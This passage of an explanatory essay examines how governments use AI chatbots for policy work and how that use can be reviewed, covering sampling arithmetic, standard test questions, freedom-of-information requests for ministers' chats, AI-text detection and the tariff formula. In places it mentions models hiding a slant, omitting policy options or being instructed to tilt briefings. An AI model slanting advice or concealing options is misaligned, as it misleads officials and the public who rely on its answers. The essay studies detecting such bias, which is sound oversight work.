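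Other departments chose commercial products. The Ministry of Justice tried ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft 365 Copilot with more than 2,000 staff, including some in policy, and the tax authority, HMRC, chose Copilot. Officials who might have shared one government chatbot now use several products, which their departments buy and manage separately.

### What a centre can see

With a shared tool, a central unit can find every exchange in one place and one format. The unit knows when the model or the hidden instructions changed, and for whom. If twenty departments ask about the cost of the same tax, the unit can compare the answers. If it finds a fault, it can correct the fault for everyone on the same day.

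DSIT could have got all of this from Redbox but chose not to look. It had good reason, because staff trusted Redbox with sensitive documents and might have hesitated to do so if administrators could read them. A shared tool makes central review possible, but someone still has to decide to do it and arrange lawful access.

Once departments buy different products, their logs have different fields and expire at different times, and vendors update their models on different days. This makes it harder to combine evidence from several departments. The evidence within each department may still be better than before, because Copilot can keep prompts in staff mailboxes, whereas nobody could read the prompts in Redbox.

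A central unit could solve part of this by using contracts to require a common format for logs, notice of each model change and a copy of the vendor's instructions. That may be difficult in the United States. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulatory law, argues that the usual rules for buying commercial products make it hard to compel disclosure of training data, model weights (the numbers that determine a model's answers) and audit logs. It concludes that agencies generally can't buy a model under those rules and still comply with the law on making regulations.

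That conclusion seems too pessimistic about tilt. A reviewer can measure a model's tilt by asking it questions, as Pradhan and colleagues did with three models whose weights they could not download. But reviewers need the logs of what staff asked, so a government with limited bargaining power should insist on those first.

### How central review could work

A review unit could work in four steps:

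1. **Sample.** The unit draws policy exchanges at random. Two reviewers separately compare each answer with its sources and with the finished document, without knowing who wrote it. They look for missing options, unsupported claims and evidence that the answer played down.
2. **Compare.** The unit groups exchanges on the same subject and checks whether recommendations differ by user, department or model.
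3. **Test.** The unit keeps a set of standard policy questions and puts them to every approved tool, from both sides of each issue and many times over. It repeats this after each change to a model or its instructions.
4. **Report.** The unit sends its methods, results and corrections to an audit office or the legislature, which can draw a sample of its own.

In the pesticide case, the first step would have exposed the eight missing studies if the reviewers had opened all twelve. The third step would have been demanding for Redbox, whose developers typically released a new version more than once a week. A unit whose tool changes that often could run a short automatic test on every release and the full set only when the model or its instructions change.

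Reviewers will often disagree about what counts as a fault. The Incubator for AI tested Consult, its tool for sorting consultation responses into themes, on more than 50,000 responses about the water industry. Two groups of experts checked its work, and Neowin reports that they agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Deciding whether a summary is slanted is surely harder than picking a theme. The unit should therefore publish how often its reviewers agreed, or readers will think its fault rate is more exact than it is.

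### How many exchanges to read

Suppose a fault is present in 1% of policy exchanges. A randomly chosen exchange has a 0.99 chance of being free of it, so the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one case is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The sample size needed hardly changes with the total number of exchanges, so a sample of 300 is enough for a small ministry or a whole government. If two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every exchange in the sample, the review would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time.

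The 95% chance holds only if the reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they miss half the cases, the chance falls to 78%. The chance also falls if the unit samples all exchanges instead of only those about policy. If a fifth of exchanges concern policy, roughly the share in *GovChat*, a fault in 1% of policy exchanges appears in 0.2% of all exchanges. A sample of 300 then has only a 45% chance of including a faulty exchange.

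Detecting a tilt takes far more cases, because no single case proves it. Suppose half the briefings written with one chatbot recommend the stricter option, and the unit wants to know whether another chatbot raises that to 55%. The number of briefings it needs from each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the chatbots do not differ, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance in the two groups, and the final term is the square of the difference.

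Because of that square, halving the difference to 2.5 points raises the number to about 6,300 per group, while doubling it to 10 points lowers the number to about 385. Ten points is roughly the effect that Aldahoul and colleagues found when they instructed a model to argue for a side. A review unit could therefore detect such an instruction much more easily than a mild lean.

Few governments write 3,120 briefings that are similar enough to compare. Even if one did, the briefings written with different chatbots would differ for other reasons. A finance ministry and an environment ministry that used different chatbots, for example, would probably make different recommendations even without them. Standard questions avoid this problem because every model gets the same ones, and software can collect thousands of answers overnight. The questions must be varied, though, because asking ten questions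 156 times each would show only how a model answers those ten. It makes sense to use staff's real exchanges with chatbots to find faults and standard questions to measure tilt.

### Whether any government does this

It is unclear whether any government reviews officials' exchanges in this way. DSIT and the trade department describe no such review of Redbox or its successor, and Queensland's auditors found that the state's transport department was not using its dashboard to monitor staff. A government could be conducting such reviews without publicizing them.

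British officials have carried out similar reviews of tools that handle the public's questions and opinions. In two trials of a public chatbot, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about subjects like tax and visas, and the Government Digital Service measured accuracy, safety and user trust (*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). For a consultation on disability benefits, 125 reviewers assessed how Consult had sorted more than 85,000 responses, and left its themes unchanged for 73% of them. So the British government has people who know how to review AI output on a large scale. It would need to extend their work to the questions officials ask AI and the material ministers read.

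### Discretion, restriction or a shared platform

Governments could also rely on well-trained staff instead of central review. Officials know their subject and what each document is for, and no central unit could write a rule for every task. Good judgement also applies to any tool, including new ones. Britain has invested in this approach. The Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025) announced four 15-minute training modules for all civil servants, and left each department to choose its tools and set the rules for using them. HMRC, the tax authority, requires 90 minutes of training before staff get Copilot. An HMRC director wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted by Computer Weekly, that the training was meant to remind staff that every use of AI there needs "human oversight and judgement".

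Training is the only approach that still has an effect when an official uses a personal chatbot. That is a considerable advantage, because shadow use seems to be common. But an official's judgement leaves no evidence for others to check. Many of the people Mikalef and colleagues interviewed already had their own safeguards, and still used AI for briefings because they considered briefings low-risk. A short course also can't teach someone to notice a slant that a model hides, as Muse did, or an option that it leaves out.

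Supporters of restricting staff to approved tools can reply that a department can't log, test or correct software it doesn't know about. A clear ban also makes fault easier to establish. The pesticide adviser could not claim to be unsure whether an app was allowed if the ministry had banned it. The Cabinet Office took this approach when it blocked ChatGPT and gave staff Redbox.

Mikalef and colleagues and Public First both found that staff turned to outside tools when the official ones were poor, which is a serious problem for a ban with a poor substitute. A ban might work better if the approved tool were as good as ChatGPT. Redbox's growing number of users doesn't show whether this is true, because they may have kept using other tools as well.

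The argument for a shared platform with review is that it can find a kind of fault that the other two approaches can't. A trained official with an approved tool sees one answer at a time. If a model favours the cheaper option in 55% of cases instead of 50%, the government as a whole can shift towards cheaper options even when every official who uses the model is careful and honest.

But a government platform may not keep up with commercial products. The government built Redbox, a popular AI tool, and then closed it because commercial products had caught up. If a government chatbot falls behind, staff will switch to personal accounts, and its log will cover less and less of their work. Officials who dislike being monitored may switch sooner.

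Review is the more valuable half, and it does not need a single platform. A central unit can put the same questions to every product that departments buy. It can also pick 300 submissions to ministers at random, instead of sampling from logs, and ask each author for the AI exchanges behind them. A sample of logs would never include the adviser's conversation on the train, but a sample of submissions might include the pesticide paper, and reviewers would then ask where its three options came from while the adviser still remembered. An adviser could lie, but that would be riskier than not mentioning a chat nobody had asked about.

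### The dangers of a strong centre

If a government has all its staff use one model, every department is exposed to the same bias. Departments may then make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Redbox reduced this risk by offering several models, although most users could still have picked the same one.

Whoever writes a shared tool's instructions can also influence everyone who uses it. The Cabinet Office's *The People Factor* describes Assist, a chatbot for government communicators that is used in more than 200 organisations and builds the profession's official frameworks and policies into its answers. Consistency is a reasonable goal for press officers. In a tool for policy advice, an instruction like "always consider the cost to business" would sound harmless but could reorder the evidence in thousands of briefings. The criteria behind a tool like the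 Submissions Checker deserve the same attention, because officials will learn to write papers that pass it.

Redbox's developers added as few instructions as they could because detailed ones had produced confusing answers. This limited their own influence but left more to the companies that made the models. Whether a government prefers few instructions or detailed ones, the people who write them should not also review the results.

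Review can become political. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group that opposes AI-written regulations, notes that President Trump issued an order in July 2025 called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The title names the kind of bias the government expects to find. A review unit that reported to the same president would find it much easier to announce a left-wing bias than a right-wing one.

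The test questions would be safer with an audit office that answers to the legislature. The office could agree on the questions with several parties before anyone saw the results, and publish them only after they had been used, so that vendors could not train their models to pass.

Even an independent reviewer will struggle to say what a balanced answer is. A model that usually favours stricter pesticide rules may be biased, or the evidence may support stricter rules. The unit would be wise to begin with changes in a model's answers that are hard to defend from any political position, such as a different reading of the evidence when the minister's party changes, or a different set of options after an unannounced update. It can report these changes without taking a view on pesticides.

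### Rules drafted with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation has given its staff strong central direction to use AI. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December, a presenter had promoted the idea to more than 100 staff, including division heads and senior lawyers. According to one person there, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. When the presenter gave it a topic, Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule, but one staff member recalled that the regulatory text was missing.

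The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted complete draft rules within 30 days of the first idea and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write one. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." The rules cover matters such as aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals.

This plan solves one problem of individual discretion. Senior people have openly decided that staff should use AI and which tool to use, so Congress knows whom to question if a rule goes wrong. But ProPublica describes no plan to sample the drafts, compare Gemini with another model or test it after updates. Staff would check the output themselves, and one feared that the job would become to "proofread this machine product". Someone proofreading a draft can correct a wrong figure but has no particular reason to ask which alternatives Gemini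 left out.

The schedule would also make checking harder. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers. The White House's regulatory office would still review the finished drafts, but a reviewer who sees only a draft would be in much the same position as the minister in the pesticide case.

ProPublica's account relies on internal records and interviews with six staff members, and the department did not respond to its questions. Some of the plan may have been salesmanship. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading the way, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

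The plan's progress since then is unclear. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. There seems to be no later account of what happened to that rule, or of any published transportation rule that Gemini drafted.

Elsewhere in the government, several agencies were using or testing AI in rulemaking, mostly for the narrower task of managing public comments, according to an August 2026 report summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses comments with a generative AI tool. Former officials warned that courts could overturn rules made with AI's help. Newhouse (2026) describes a similar concern in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, that AI could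 make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

The Transportation Department could run a small test of its plan before relying on it. It could give Gemini the evidence behind twenty safety rules that experienced staff wrote before the department had the tool, ask for a draft of each, and have specialists compare the drafts with the rules the department adopted. Gemini may have been trained on the published rules, which would inflate its results, so the department should include some that it never published. If the drafts repeatedly left out the same kind of safeguard, the department would find out before it issued a new rule with that gap.

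## What people outside government can find out

Outsiders can't run a test like that because they don't have the department's unpublished rules. They can ask for officials' conversations with chatbots, compare the replies with what ministers tell journalists, or search published documents for signs of AI use. Official registers list tools but not what people asked them. Requests for conversations have sometimes worked very well, as in the Washington cities and the other places covered by *GovChat*, but national governments have released far less.

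### Seven questions to ChatGPT

In Britain, a requester has to describe the information clearly enough for a department to find it. The department then searches for the information, estimates the cost, checks for exemptions, and either releases it or refuses. A requester who disagrees can complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and then appeal to a tribunal.

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in the job. In January 2025 Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist writing for *New Scientist*, asked Kyle's department, DSIT, for his full ChatGPT history. DSIT refused on grounds of cost (*Response*, 2025). A central government department can refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would cost more than £600, which is equivalent to 24 hours of work under the rules.

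When a user exports their history, OpenAI supplies a readable web page of the conversations, any attachments, and a data file that is hard to read. The calculation depended on the format of that data file. The request was for the whole export, so DSIT counted the time needed to convert the file and to separate Kyle's official chats from his personal ones. It considered that it held only the official ones.

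DSIT also told Stokel-Walker that if he asked for "a plain text copy" of what Kyle had typed and received as secretary of state, staff could copy it from the web page within the limit. DSIT received a request in those words the same day, 11 February, and released the text a month later. Staff still had to separate official chats from personal ones, so the data file must have accounted for much of the estimated cost.

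The text that DSIT released contains seven questions and ChatGPT's answers. Kyle asked which podcasts to appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion means, and wanted simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum". Only one question was about a policy problem. He asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including cost, a shortage of skills and a lack of government support, and suggested training programmes and government grants, without citing any sources.

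Readers can't tell from the released text whether ChatGPT influenced British policy. Most human briefings on the subject would probably mention cost and skills too. The text has no dates, so nobody can check whether a grant scheme came before or after ChatGPT's answer. It also doesn't name the model, or show what Kyle did next or how many chats DSIT left out as personal.

Still, DSIT did not claim an exemption for any of the seven exchanges. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that a data expert was "surprised" by the release and thought it could set a precedent.

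### The refusals that followed

DSIT's later replies suggest that it did not. In March 2025 someone asked for the official prompts that four of Kyle's junior ministers had given ChatGPT and other generative AI systems. DSIT confirmed that it held the information but refused the request as "vexatious". In British law a request can be vexatious purely because of the work it would cause. Departments use this ground when they would have to search a large amount of material for scattered exempt passages, because time spent checking for exemptions does not count towards the £600 limit.

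This refusal is hard to reconcile with another reply DSIT gave on the same day, 10 April, to a request covering all its ministers since July 2024. There, DSIT pointed to Kyle's seven questions and wrote that its other ministers "have not used ChatGPT in an official capacity". Both replies could be accurate if the four ministers had made heavy use of other tools, such as Copilot.

A clerical error seems at least as likely. The refusal mentions Kyle's ChatGPT history, which the request did not, and advises the requester to ask for an email with a particular subject line. The same text appears in DSIT's refusal to release internal emails and messages about the *New Scientist* story, where the advice makes sense. DSIT may have pasted the reasons from one reply into the other. If so, the public still has no proper explanation of what DSIT held on the four ministers.

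Broader requests failed too. DSIT refused a request for chats by all UK ministers because just finding out whether it held any would exceed the cost limit. It suggested that the requester name a chatbot, a minister and a range of dates, but warned that it might still refuse. DSIT also refused a request for the chats of all its own staff. These refusals are easier to defend, since a department that doesn't store chats centrally would have to search account by account.

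But a narrow request can miss relevant records. One requester asked for ministers' ChatGPT conversations "using government email accounts" between December 2024 and mid-March 2025. DSIT replied that it held none, although it had just published Kyle's. He had probably used a personal account, or his undated questions may have fallen outside the period. The reply was accurate, but it would have been misleading without the earlier release.

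Freedom of information requests are easiest to answer when they name a person and a few tools. Someone asked Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) for prompts that Sir Ian Diamond, then the head of the UK Statistics Authority, had typed into Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude. The ONS's reply, *FOI reference*, said in one sentence that it held none because he did not use those tools.

A reporter investigating the pesticide rule would do best to request the adviser's exchanges about spraying near rivers, on any tool or account, from the week before the submission. To write that request, the reporter would already have to know who advised the minister and when, and suspect that the adviser had used a chatbot. The ministry would correctly reply that it held nothing, because the adviser had deleted the conversation.

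### Appeals and regulator decisions

The ICO confirmed in May 2026 that prompts staff write for work are subject to information requests, but it does not seem to have ruled on a refusal to release any since then. The most similar decision is the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), from June. It allowed the Home Office to withhold an evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum applications, under exemptions for the formulation of government policy and for information given in confidence. A department could use the policy exemption to withhold chats about a policy it was still developing, much as Pennsylvania's governor used an exemption for internal deliberations.

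Requesters also struggle to challenge a public body's claim that it holds no information. In an earlier case, the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), someone asked for information about the Home Office's use of ChatGPT, and the department said it held none. The ICO accepted this on the balance of probabilities. Outsiders rarely have evidence to the contrary unless a minister has mentioned using a chatbot.

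Other rulings have gone against departments. In ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025), the regulator decided that the department could not withhold information about its AI tools just because it planned to publish that information in the official register. eCase's *Under the microscope* (2026) describes a decision, unrelated to AI, that departments need solid evidence before they use cost as a reason not to say whether they hold information. DSIT cited cost as its reason for not searching all ministers' chats, so a similar refusal might now be easier to challenge.

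An appeal can take a long time. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) describes a request made to the tax authority, HMRC, in December 2023 by Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research. He asked how one of HMRC's compliance teams used language models, after taxpayers had received letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning. HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information, then tried to retract this by refusing to confirm or deny it. The ICO agreed with HMRC.

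The tribunal overruled them in 2025, comparing the retraction to forcing a genie back into its bottle. HMRC had offered no evidence that confirming its use of language models would help fraudsters. But after more than a year and a half, Elsbury had won only the right to a proper answer, which could still be a refusal on other grounds.

### An hour or two a day

AlgorithmWatch tried *New Scientist*'s approach in Germany, asking for the prompts that the chancellor, the digital minister and the research minister had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had so far not used AI chatbots in that role.

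But Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots, especially Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. According to AlgorithmWatch, he gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. If he did this on only 100 days a year, that would still be 100 to 200 hours. Like the pesticide adviser, he was also asking for new ideas.

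Both statements could be true. The ministry may count only chats on its own systems or chats connected with a particular file, and regard the rest as the minister's private thinking. AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to see how a digital minister's thinking could fall outside the job. The objection is surely right for any time he spent on digital policy, but he isn't quoted as saying what he was thinking about.

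The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The chancellor's office had missed its deadline to answer by the time AlgorithmWatch published its account. Its answer would be especially interesting because the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a planned pension law and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording".

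British ministers have since given answers like Wildberger's. According to the reply to an April 2026 request, reported by Tech.eu, neither Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle, nor Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. Kendall told the BBC, "I use AI personally rather than at work". Narayan also uses AI personally, reportedly ChatGPT for "core research" and background information.

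An AI minister's personal and official research on AI may look identical. In its first reply about Kyle, DSIT applied a subject-matter test, under which it held any information related to its role or functions. By that test, a chat about AI policy would be official even if Narayan had it on a private phone on a Sunday. But the minister may be the only person who can see the account and therefore apply the test.

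The reply also covered only the two ministers' own use. A government spokesperson told Tech.eu that officials were using "a range of AI tools to support the work that they direct". Someone who wanted to know whether AI had influenced Kendall's decisions would need to ask how the people who write her briefings use it.

The Scottish Government had little evidence beyond ministers' word about whether they used ChatGPT. Its *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* (2025) reports no logged visits to ChatGPT by ministers on government devices. The request covered the period from the start of 2024, but the government keeps these logs for six months, so in April 2025 they would have reached back only to about October 2024. They also wouldn't cover a minister's own phone. For the political appointees who advise ministers, the government's *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation* relies on the advisers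 themselves, who "have confirmed they do not use AI for Government business".

Governments could make such replies much more useful by adding a few sentences that list the accounts and devices they searched, say whether anyone asked the minister about private ones, and explain how they decided which chats were official. The German ministry, for example, could have explained why it did not count Wildberger's one or two hours a day.

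### Looking for AI in published text

Researchers can test published documents for AI-generated text without asking the government for anything. Atkinson and O'Bryan tested 3,068 documents from their ten American and Chinese sources, published in 2021 and between 2024 and April 2026. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a document into passages, classifies each one, and estimates the fraction of the text that is AI-generated.

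Atkinson and O'Bryan found that the average fraction of a document flagged as AI text was near zero in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By 2026 it had risen to 0.05 for the American sources (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11) and 0.07 for the Chinese ones (0.02 to 0.12). These intervals overlap too much to show which country's documents contain more AI text. An average of 0.05 could mean that AI wrote one document in twenty, or that every document contains a few flagged sentences.

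The 2021 result covers 864 documents, so it is good evidence that Pangram seldom mistakes ordinary government prose for AI text, but it doesn't measure how much AI text the detector misses. Paraphrasing and deliberate evasion can fool detectors, and few independent researchers have tested Pangram on Chinese. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also have begun to write like it. Some of the 2026 samples are tiny, with 13 news items from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and five from the White House science office.

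Detection errors matter much more when someone accuses a particular author. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 documents, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 45 documents correctly and about 10 wrongly, so nearly one accusation in five would be false. (These error rates are invented, not Pangram's.) Atkinson and O'Bryan sensibly advise reporting overall trends rather than making confident claims about single documents.

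Pangram also helped to fund the study, and it benefits when researchers use its detector to find AI text in government documents. Atkinson and O'Bryan disclose the grant. They chose Pangram's detector because independent evaluations had rated it the strongest commercial one, which is a fair reason. Running another company's detector on the same documents would show how much the result depends on Pangram's.

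Even a perfect detector could identify who wrote a text without identifying who chose the policy. The highest American scores were for essays in an army journal and DARPA's news items, many of which describe finished research. The highest Chinese scores were for bodies closer to policymaking, including 0.13 for the internet regulator, and this looks like evidence that AI is involved in Chinese policy.

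But one of the regulator's documents that Pangram flagged in full is a commentary praising a plan for digital services for foreign visitors. Eleven government departments had already issued the plan, so a chatbot could have written the whole commentary without affecting it.

The AI-text detector Pangram found no sign of AI writing in 386 documents about AI from the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal of rules and notices. That doesn't rule out a chatbot's influence, because officials may have put its ideas into their own words. The study also tested only the first 50,000 characters of 123 of the documents, so it would have missed any AI text after that point.

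### The tariff formula

Several chatbots, when asked how to fix trade deficits, gave the same formula that was behind the American tariffs of April 2025. This case is a good test of how much anyone can infer from a published result.

The formula divides the US trade deficit in goods with a country by the value of the goods imported from it. The administration then halved the result and set a minimum of 10%. For example, if a country sells the United States $100 billion of goods and buys $40 billion, the deficit is $60 billion. The formula gives 60%, so the tariff is 30%.

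The administration's own account was more elaborate. The Office of the US Trade Representative published a method for finding the tariff that would bring trade with each country into balance:

tariff = (*m* − *x*) / (*e* × *p* × *m*)

Here *m* is US imports from the country and *x* is US exports to it. The term *e* measures how strongly demand for imports responds to their price, and *p* is the share of a tariff that importers pay through higher prices. The trade office set *e* at 4 and *p* at 0.25, which multiply to 1 and leave the simpler formula.

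This account explains the arithmetic but not who first suggested it. Economists on the staff may have started with the longer equation and chosen convenient values. Or someone may have started with the simple division, having got it from a chatbot or thought of it themselves, and a colleague may have added the economics later. A government that sees trade deficits as proof of unfair treatment could easily arrive at this formula without a chatbot, because dividing the deficit by imports is the most obvious way to turn it into a percentage. Chatbots may give the same answer for the same reason.

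The chatbot tests are also weaker than they look. Asking a chatbot how to fix trade deficits already gives it the idea that deficits are the problem, the most distinctive part of the policy. A chatbot that could search the web after the announcement might have found the formula in the news.

How much the match proves depends on how likely staff were to choose the formula without a chatbot. Suppose there was a 20% chance that they had asked a chatbot for a method, and an 80% chance that it would then have led them to this formula. If staff working alone would have chosen the formula 40% of the time, the match raises the chance that they used a chatbot from 20% to about 33%:

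(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33

If they would have chosen it only 4% of the time, the chance rises to about 83%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the administration knows the real ones.

The formula produced high tariffs on some very poor countries that buy few American goods. Careful experts might have been expected to notice this, but it suggests only that nobody corrected the results. According to AlgorithmWatch, the chatbots warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried many risks. If staff did get the formula from a chatbot, they probably saw a warning and ignored it, and a record of the exchange would show that too.

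To settle the question, an investigator would need the earliest spreadsheet or email containing the formula, and any earlier chatbot conversations by the people working on the tariffs. A chat that proposed the formula, followed by a spreadsheet that used it, would be strong evidence that the chatbot supplied it. If the spreadsheet came first, the chatbot could at most have confirmed a choice already made. Finding no chats would not rule out a chatbot, because staff could have used one on their own phones. The investigator would then have to question them under oath.
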